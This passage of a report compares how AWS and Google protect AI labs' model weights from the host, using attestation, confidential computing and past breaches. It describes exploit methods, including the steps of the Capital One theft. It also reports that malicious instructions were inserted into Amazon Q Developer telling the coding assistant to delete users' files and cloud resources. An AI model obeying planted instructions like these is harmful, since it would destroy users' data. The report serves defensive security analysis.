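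Nitro restricts who can log in and is designed to give Amazon's staff no way to reach the weights. Encrypted memory is a separate protection, meant to keep the weights safe even if someone does gain access.

Since September 2025, AWS customers have been able to check what software is running on their machines, including those with AI chips, through a feature called attestation (AWS, 2025). The customer makes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it intends to run, and a component of Nitro reports the fingerprint of what is actually running. If the two match, the customer knows that nobody has changed its software. Previously, a customer could lock its own administrators out of a machine but could not verify that a given machine was locked. The check still relies on Amazon's hardware to report the fingerprint accurately, so it cannot show that Nitro itself is sound.

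Training also leaves copies of the weights in storage. AWS says its staff have no technical means of accessing several of its services, including its rented machines and its encryption-key service. It does not list S3, its main storage service, among them, although the list may be incomplete. For other services, AWS limits and logs employees' access and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. A lab can encrypt its stored files so that AWS cannot use the key without the lab's authorisation. An AWS employee who reached the weights in S3 would then get only an encrypted file.

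AWS does not let storage devices leave its data centres until staff have wiped or destroyed them. That rule covers the drives AWS knows about, and AWS would have to rely on physical checks to catch any others.

### Who controls a model on Bedrock

A lab that rents a Trainium machine runs its own software on it. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the model in an account that the model's developer cannot access, and each developer's models have a separate account, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Older documentation quoted on the question-and-answer site AWS re:Post describes an "escrow account" to which the developer uploads its model.

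In December 2025 AWS described Mantle, a new system for running these models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that Mantle contains no remote-login tools and runs only software that Amazon has signed. The parts that handle model weights also use attestation. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models now run on Mantle.

Amazon's staff should therefore have no ordinary way to read a model's weights while the model runs on Bedrock. AWS is less clear about the stored copy that Mantle loads. It defines "zero operator access" in terms of customers' data, such as prompts and answers, but on Bedrock the lab supplies the model, not the customer. AWS may well protect the stored weights just as strictly, but it has not said so. No outside review of Mantle appears to be public.

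The rule that a model's maker cannot see customers' prompts has also changed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers in *Data retention* that using either model meant sharing their prompts with Anthropic, which would keep them for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that customers had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data away from model makers, and that AWS had not warned them of the change.

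AWS has since reversed this and now keeps prompts to Fable 5 and its two successors itself, again for up to 30 days, without passing them to Anthropic. AWS employees may read some of them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits this review to traffic that an automated system has flagged, but the data-retention rules allow it for any request. For OpenAI's main models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, and a program checks it.

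These exceptions concern prompts and do not give anyone access to weights. But Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice if, for example, a Bedrock customer is collecting millions of Claude's answers to train a model to imitate it.

### Google's machines and hosted models

Google allows its staff to access a cloud customer's data for certain reasons, such as handling a support request. For many services, it shows the customer a log of this access, and customers can also require Google to ask permission first. A lab could use the log to see whether a technician had opened its files, but it would be relying on Google to record every access.

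Google also tries to stop its engineers from running unapproved software. A second engineer must normally review any program that handles users' data, and Google's systems check that the running program came from the reviewed code. Google's Titan chip checks a server's firmware when the server starts, much as Nitro's security chip does. These controls resemble Amazon's, but Amazon also claims that no employee can log in to its Nitro servers, and Google makes no such claim about the servers that run its cloud.

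A lab has fewer hardware protections on Google's own AI chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack essay by elsiejang1, notes that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, although Anthropic trains and runs models on them. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs and is meant to keep users' data private even from Google. Google appears not to have offered Anthropic an equivalent system to protect Claude's weights.

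For Claude's users, Google's model-hosting service works much like Bedrock. They send prompts to Google and never receive the weights. In its instructions, Anthropic has recommended that these customers keep their own 30-day log of prompts, and has said that this gives neither Google nor Anthropic access to the contents. Those instructions predate Claude Fable 5, so the rules for the newest models may differ.

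Google appears to have published nothing about who can access a partner's weights that is as specific as Amazon's account of Mantle. Google's protections may be just as good, but outsiders have less information to judge them by.

### Amazon's incidents

The best-known theft from AWS was a customer-side failure. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, who had left her job as an AWS engineer in 2016, copied the records of about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank. She did it as follows:

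1. Capital One ran a firewall on a rented AWS machine and had misconfigured it, so that an outsider could make it send requests to other addresses.
2. Thompson made it send a request to AWS's metadata service, which gives each rented machine temporary login credentials.
3. Those credentials could list and read Capital One's files in S3, far more than a firewall needed to do.
4. She used them to download the files. Capital One had encrypted its data, but the access she gained also let her decrypt it.

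Thompson had worked for Amazon, but there is no public evidence that she used its internal systems, and her technique was already well known. Capital One learned of the theft from a stranger's email four months after it happened. US regulators later fined the bank $80 million.

Amazon's metadata service made the theft easier by giving credentials to anyone who could make the machine request them. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation of Amazon. That November AWS released a version that blocks most attacks of this type, but left the old version available. A lab could lose its weights in the same way if it gave a minor program permission to read and decrypt them. Nitro would not help, because the thief does not need access to the underlying server.

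Two later failures were Amazon's own, and both involved how it publishes software. In July 2025 an outsider added malicious instructions to an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The instructions told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon found that an error in the code had stopped the instructions from running, and that no customer's resources were affected.

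The next month, Wiz found that it could take over several of Amazon's public code repositories. Amazon had left two characters out of a rule that decided whose changes could start an automatic build, so the rule accepted any account number that contained an approved one. One of the repositories held a toolkit that AWS's own web console and many customers use. An attacker might have been able to hide code in it and collect login details across much of AWS. Amazon fixed the mistake within two days and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it. Wiz published the details in January 2026, and Amazon confirmed the flaw.

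In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust reported a weakness in a part of Bedrock that runs code written by AI agents. It found that a mode meant to cut this code off from the internet still let it look up web addresses, and an attacker can hide stolen data in those lookups. AWS treated this as intended behaviour and changed its documentation. The weakness threatened the data of customers who use agents, but BeyondTrust did not report any access to model weights.

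AWS's most disruptive failure of 2025, an outage that October, came from a fault in its own software and involved no intruder.

### Google's incidents

In December 2009, Google discovered Operation Aurora, an attack in which Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from its corporate network and saw limited information from two Gmail accounts, such as email subject lines. The New York Times later reported that the stolen property included software from the system that handled logins to most of Google's services.

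In response, Google stopped treating its office network as safe. Under its new design, BeyondCorp, an employee's access to each program depends on who they are and which device they use, even inside a Google office. By 2017 Google also required employees to log in with a physical security key, and in 2018 it reported that nobody had successfully phished an employee's work account since. With that requirement, an attacker could not have logged in with only a guessed password, as Midnight Blizzard did at Microsoft.

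These defences did not extend to everything Google uses. In June 2025 criminals used phone calls to trick their way into a Google database hosted by the software company Salesforce, and took contact details of small businesses. That August other hackers stole login tokens from Salesloft, which makes a sales chat tool, and used them to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to the tool. Google's own systems were not at fault in the second case.

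The case most relevant to an AI lab is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers, including the design of its TPU chips and the software that runs large training jobs on them. He got past Google's checks by pasting the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Google discovered the uploads only months after they had ended. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

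Ding took detailed information about the type of machine that also runs Claude, though prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model weights. Reviewing software before it runs does not stop an employee from copying documents they are allowed to read.

Researchers have found flaws in Google's model-hosting service too. In November 2024 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious model uploaded to a customer's project could copy the other models the customer had trained there. Unlike most of the flaws described here, this one let an attacker copy model weights, but only those in one customer's project. Unit 42 did not show that the attack could reach Claude or Gemini, and Google has fixed the flaw. In March 2026 Unit 42 reported that AI agents on the service had excessive permissions by default. An attacker who controlled an agent could read the customer's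 stored files and download some of Google's private software. Google advised customers to set narrower permissions themselves.

### Comparing the three records

Microsoft has the worst public security record of the three companies. Part of the difference is well documented, but some of it could reflect how much outsiders have been able to see.

| Apparent difference | Basis |
|---|---|
| Microsoft protected its signing keys less well than its rivals in 2023 | Documented by the Board, though it relied on the rivals' own accounts of their systems |
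| AWS staff cannot log in to the servers under customers' machines, while Google's staff can sometimes reach customers' data | Documented as a design by each company. Nobody has published a practical test |
| Recent flaws exposed nearly every tenant or database at Microsoft | Documented at Microsoft. The lack of an equally broad recent case at Google or AWS is partly an absence of reports |
| State hackers read Microsoft's corporate email, and are not known to have read Amazon's | Documented at Microsoft. For Amazon, only an absence of reports |
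| No provider is known to have lost a lab's weights | Only an absence of reports, for all three |

Microsoft also runs far more of the world's office email and login systems than Amazon or Google, especially for governments. Both of its major intrusions targeted email, which attracts spies whoever hosts it. Google was attacked for the same reason in 2009. Amazon has little email business, so its record is weaker evidence of how it would cope with such an attack. A breach of government email is also less directly relevant to a lab that only rents computers than a failure in storage or virtualisation.

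AWS has also had flaws that crossed the boundary between customers. In January 2022 the security company Orca disclosed one in AWS Glue, a data-preparation service, that could have given Orca access to other customers' data. AWS fixed it quickly and found no evidence of abuse. Microsoft's recent flaws were broader, but keeping customers separate is difficult for every large provider.

Differences in disclosure could make two equally secure companies look very different. Suppose each suffers four serious intrusions in ten years. If each intrusion at the first company has a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, there is about a 6 per cent chance that none will. If the chance for each intrusion at the second company is 20 per cent, there is about a 41 per cent chance that none will become public.

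The intrusions at Microsoft were unusually likely to become public, because the victims included senior officials and the State Department found the first one itself. If spies had copied files from a private company's storage on AWS or Google Cloud, the company might never have noticed, and neither the company nor the provider would necessarily have had to tell the public.

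## Encrypting a model against the company that hosts it

A lab may never learn that its host has lost a copy of its model, but it can try to make such copies useless. Encrypting stored files helps, but a machine still has to decrypt the model to run it. Confidential computing removes much of this remaining risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware, which the host's administrators and management software are not supposed to be able to read.

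### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, sets out roughly the following sequence:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in the host's storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The host starts a loading program in the protected area. The program contains no secrets, so the lab and the host can both inspect it.
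3. The hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program, which would be completely different if anyone had altered a single character. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key of its own. This signed proof, known as an attestation, also includes a public key that the protected area has just created.
4. The key service checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches a program the lab has approved.
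5. If both checks succeed, the key service locks the weights' key with the new public key and sends it back. Only the protected area can unlock it.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.

The host carries all these messages, but it sees only an encrypted model and a locked key.

An ordinary key service releases a key to anyone with the right login, so a forged token like Storm-0558's might be enough to steal it. When a model is encrypted against its host, the key service checks which software is running before it releases the key, so a forged login alone is not enough. A thief could still get the key by using the login to rewrite the key service's rules.

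AI chips make this harder because they are separate from the machine's main processor, so the weights have to travel between the two. Some chips have their own protected area and exchange encrypted data with the processor. A lab can also connect an unprotected chip to the processor's protected area, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because the weights cross the connection unencrypted.

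### What OpenAI asked for in 2024

OpenAI called for this kind of protection in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024), when the first versions for AI chips were just reaching the market. It asked for chips that could prove they were genuine and unaltered, and for weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded onto the chip. It also wanted each chip to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a lab could encrypt a model for particular chips and a thief would need one of those chips as well as the file.

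OpenAI wanted the weights to be out of reach of "unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", and of anyone who recruited those employees or stole their logins. But it wrote that success was "far from given". Researchers had repeatedly found flaws in confidential computing on ordinary processors, and OpenAI expected the versions for AI chips to have flaws too.

Since then, OpenAI has published more about what it wants than about what it has installed. Its hardware chief, Richard Ho, called for secure execution paths in processors and AI chips, TechRadar reported. OpenAI has also advertised for a hardware security architect to make new hardware meet its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements".

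OpenAI may soon have more control over the hardware, because it has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and planned to begin using it by the end of 2026. If the chip can produce attestations, OpenAI could rely on its own design for them instead of Nvidia's or a host's. It would still depend on Broadcom and the factory that makes the chips.

### Anthropic's design and the people it still has to trust

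The 2025 design treats the host as a possible thief and assumes that an attacker controls every machine, network and storage system outside the protected area, whether by hacking them or through an insider. The host's technicians and executives get no more trust than a hacker who has taken over their accounts, so the argument over whether a technician counts as an "insider" does not affect the design.

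Much depends on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the host's cloud, as a standard product | Easiest to set up, and may already know how to check attestations | The host could bypass the rules. A thief who takes over the lab's administrator account could rewrite them |
| On a machine the lab controls elsewhere | The host cannot change the rules | The lab has to build a secure key service itself, and requests may cross the internet |
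| Inside the protected area | The key never leaves it | Hard to build, because some protected areas have no permanent storage |

Leaving the key in the host's key service is the most convenient option, but it is a poor defence against the host. A lab that encrypts its weights this way has to trust that service as much as before. On the paper's interpretation, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the key service to run inside the protected area.

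The paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the model. That would suit a model that a few researchers use occasionally, but it would be much harder for one that thousands of machines load at all hours.

Even with its own key service, the lab has to trust the chip maker. Someone who stole the key used to sign attestations could make an unprotected machine look protected, much as Storm-0558 forged tokens. On Nvidia chips in another company's cloud, the lab relies on Nvidia and on the maker of the main processor, usually Intel or AMD. Amazon and Google design Trainium and the TPU themselves, so a lab using those chips relies on the host itself for proof that the host isn't reading the model.

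The lab also has to trust the people who wrote the loading program, because the program can read the decrypted weights. A bug or a hidden function could send the weights out of the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the lab and the host both inspect the source code, build the program from it separately and compare the results. If the two copies match, neither side has added anything while building its copy, although a flaw in the source code would appear in both.

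Old versions are another danger. If someone finds a flaw in an approved program, the lab has to withdraw its approval of that version as well as install a new one. Otherwise an attacker could run the old version, pass the check and receive the key.

The design protects finished models only while they are running. It does not cover training, and an unencrypted backup would defeat it. The paper does not report that Anthropic has deployed the design.

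### What a lab can rent in late 2026

Nvidia's protection is the most developed, and Nvidia supports it on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of its chips. In an article, Nvidia describes theft by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for companies that supply models. This view also helps Nvidia sell the product.

The largest models run across many chips, so the connections between chips need protection too. StorageReview describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 AI chips, as the first Nvidia system to protect a whole rack and encrypt every connection in it. Nvidia says the rack is in full production.

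On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, designed for companies that develop leading models and rent whole machines. The developer runs all the software itself, without the host's virtualisation software underneath. According to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina, Google Cloud is adding support on some of its machines, and Azure, CoreWeave and Nscale also support Nvidia's confidential computing. All four supply OpenAI or Anthropic. Cohere, a smaller company, is the only model developer named in the report as a user.

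Nvidia extended its support to Grace Blackwell racks in the same announcement. These racks use the GB200 and GB300 chips that OpenAI ordered through AWS in 2025, so OpenAI's models on such racks probably ran without Nvidia's full protection until at least the month of the announcement.

For Trainium, Amazon relies mainly on Nitro and its attestation feature, in effect treating the whole rented machine as the protected area. Amazon also encrypts the memory of machines with recent processors, and lists its own Graviton chips and certain AMD and Intel chips. It does not appear to claim this for Trainium's own memory, so the weights there may be exposed to anyone who gets past Nitro.

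Google has built something similar but appears to keep it for its own use. Private AI Compute, its private service for Gemini, uses hardened TPU machines, starting with the sixth generation. Google says their security is comparable to that of a typical protected area. The machines run only software that has passed attestation, and administrators cannot access that software.

Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent a combined 100 working days reviewing the system, including the hardened TPU machines. Their review is better outside evidence than exists for Trainium.

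Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said that it serves its leading models inside protected memory. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* guesses that both are building such systems, and notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run them, mainly for users' privacy. A company can do this on a competitor's machines, as Apple does by running part of its private AI service on Google Cloud with protection from Intel and Nvidia.

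SpaceX's AI business also uses Nvidia's technology to protect its model weights on machines in other companies' buildings. SpaceX rents machines to Anthropic, but whether Anthropic gets the same protection on them is not public.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows a model down, and how much depends heavily on the chip and the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two small models on one older Nvidia chip rented from Google Cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a single machine with eight newer Nvidia chips.

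| Task | Chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts, small models | One H100 | 15 to 18 per cent less text per second; first word arrives 22 to 28 per cent later |
| Answering prompts, badly suited software | One B200 | About 35 to 39 per cent |
| Answering prompts, well-tuned software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5 to 3 per cent |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10 to 13 per cent |

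The chips calculate as fast with protection as without it, and nearly all the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction to the chip took about 16 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. Their simulated model used about 181 instructions for each step of its answer, and protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software sent all of a step's instructions as one bundle, protection made the step take only 4 per cent longer. Protection slows training more because the chips constantly exchange results and must encrypt each exchange.

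Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98 per cent of normal speed with protection on, which is consistent with the best of these measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai and Nvidia sells the chips, so both have reasons to prefer small slowdowns. But the method was sound, since each comparison used the same machine for both runs and changed only whether protection was on. Neither study tested whether the protection works.

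A lab with good engineers could probably get close to the lower figures for serving. If it spends $10 billion a year on computing to serve its models, making up for a 2 per cent slowdown would cost about $200 million. A 12 per cent slowdown in training would cost about $1.4 billion on the same budget. The cost could be higher for a leading model, because training one uses thousands of machines and none of these studies measured encrypted traffic between machines.

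Engineers also lose detailed timing and profiling tools, which Nvidia's hardware disables in protected mode because an attacker could use them to learn about the data. A lab that adjusts its software every week to use less computing power would find that work harder without them.

### When the attacker can touch the machine

In 2025 university researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attacker could obtain secrets that the hardware was supposed to protect, and make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. Nvidia's protection was affected too, because it works with those processors.

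The chip makers replied that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks of this kind. There appears to be no general fix for machines already in use, and a complete one would probably require new hardware. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a model's weights in this way.

The reply describes the product fairly, but it is less helpful to a lab that wants protection from its host, because the host owns the building and decides who may open the machines. Confidential computing can keep out a hacker with an administrator's password or an engineer working from home, but it may not keep out the team with physical access that Habryka described.

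The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". That may be enough for a hospital's records, but a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a thief could spend far more on stealing one and still gain from it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks of their design, and note that RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, require protected areas that resist them. A chip whose maker does not claim to protect against physical attacks therefore cannot meet SL4 without guards, locks or seals.

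Google claims more than Intel or AMD do here, describing its hardened TPU machines as protected against physical removal of data. But NCC Group's consultants worked remotely, so they could not have tested that claim by opening a machine.

As the essay by elsiejang1 points out, the problem of the weakest host also applies to chips, and both labs use several types. If a lab encrypts its model on one type of chip but runs it unprotected on another, a thief can target the unprotected one.

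### Other ways to keep the host out

A lab can also limit who gets near the machines, or run its best models on fewer of them. It can combine any of these measures with encryption, and some of them make up for encryption's main weakness.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Remote hackers and the host's administrators | Physical attacks; flaws in the chip or the loading program | A few per cent of speed when serving, more when training |
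| A data centre for one lab | Other tenants, and flaws in shared software | The operator's own guards and technicians | Less flexibility, and more staff to run it |
| Guarded or sealed machines | Technicians acting alone, and intruders in the building | Remote hackers; the host's management, if it controls the guards | Slower repairs and false alarms |
| Keeping the best models off shared clouds | Theft from any host that no longer holds them | Theft from the remaining sites | Lost sales and unused capacity |

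OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards data centres of their own, OpenAI through a campus leased from SB Energy and Anthropic through Anthropic Direct. Most of the money pays for computing they would need anyway, and neither has published how much is for security. A lab with its own site can choose the guards and decide who gets in, if its contract allows. But it can't hand machines back when demand falls, and it has to do work that a cloud provider would have done. Lambda, which rents machines to Anthropic, acknowledges that customers who run whole servers themselves have to manage increasingly complex systems.

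A lab could also own the data centre and have a cloud provider supply the chips and software. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AWS had begun installing complete AI systems, including Trainium chips, inside customers' own data centres. The lab would then control physical access, where confidential computing is weakest, but would still use Amazon's chips and software. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to use the service.

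In its 2024 paper, OpenAI proposed making theft harder in any building through constant monitoring and a rule that nobody works alone, as well as the limits on storage devices. It also called for research into machines that reveal tampering and into remote switches that could wipe a data centre's machines if someone broke in.

Machines that wipe themselves would sometimes do so by mistake. A lab with 10,000 of them, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each year, should expect about ten false alarms a year. A mistaken wipe hardly matters on machines that answer prompts, because the lab can load the weights again. But a training run would have to go back to its last saved copy, which might waste hours of work on thousands of chips. A remote switch is riskier because a hacker who gained control of it could shut down the lab's service.

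Keeping a model off a host is the only measure here that eliminates the risk of theft from that host. OpenAI promises a review before it deploys models at new sites, saying that some advanced models may be too risky for some environments. But withdrawing a model already on sale would lose customers who want it on their usual cloud, and Anthropic would still owe its hosts minimum payments.

A lab would give up the least by confining unreleased models to one or two well-guarded buildings, where it could also use confidential computing. These models bring in no sales from other companies' clouds, and testing them takes far fewer machines than serving the public. Training is harder to confine, because it may need more chips than those buildings hold.
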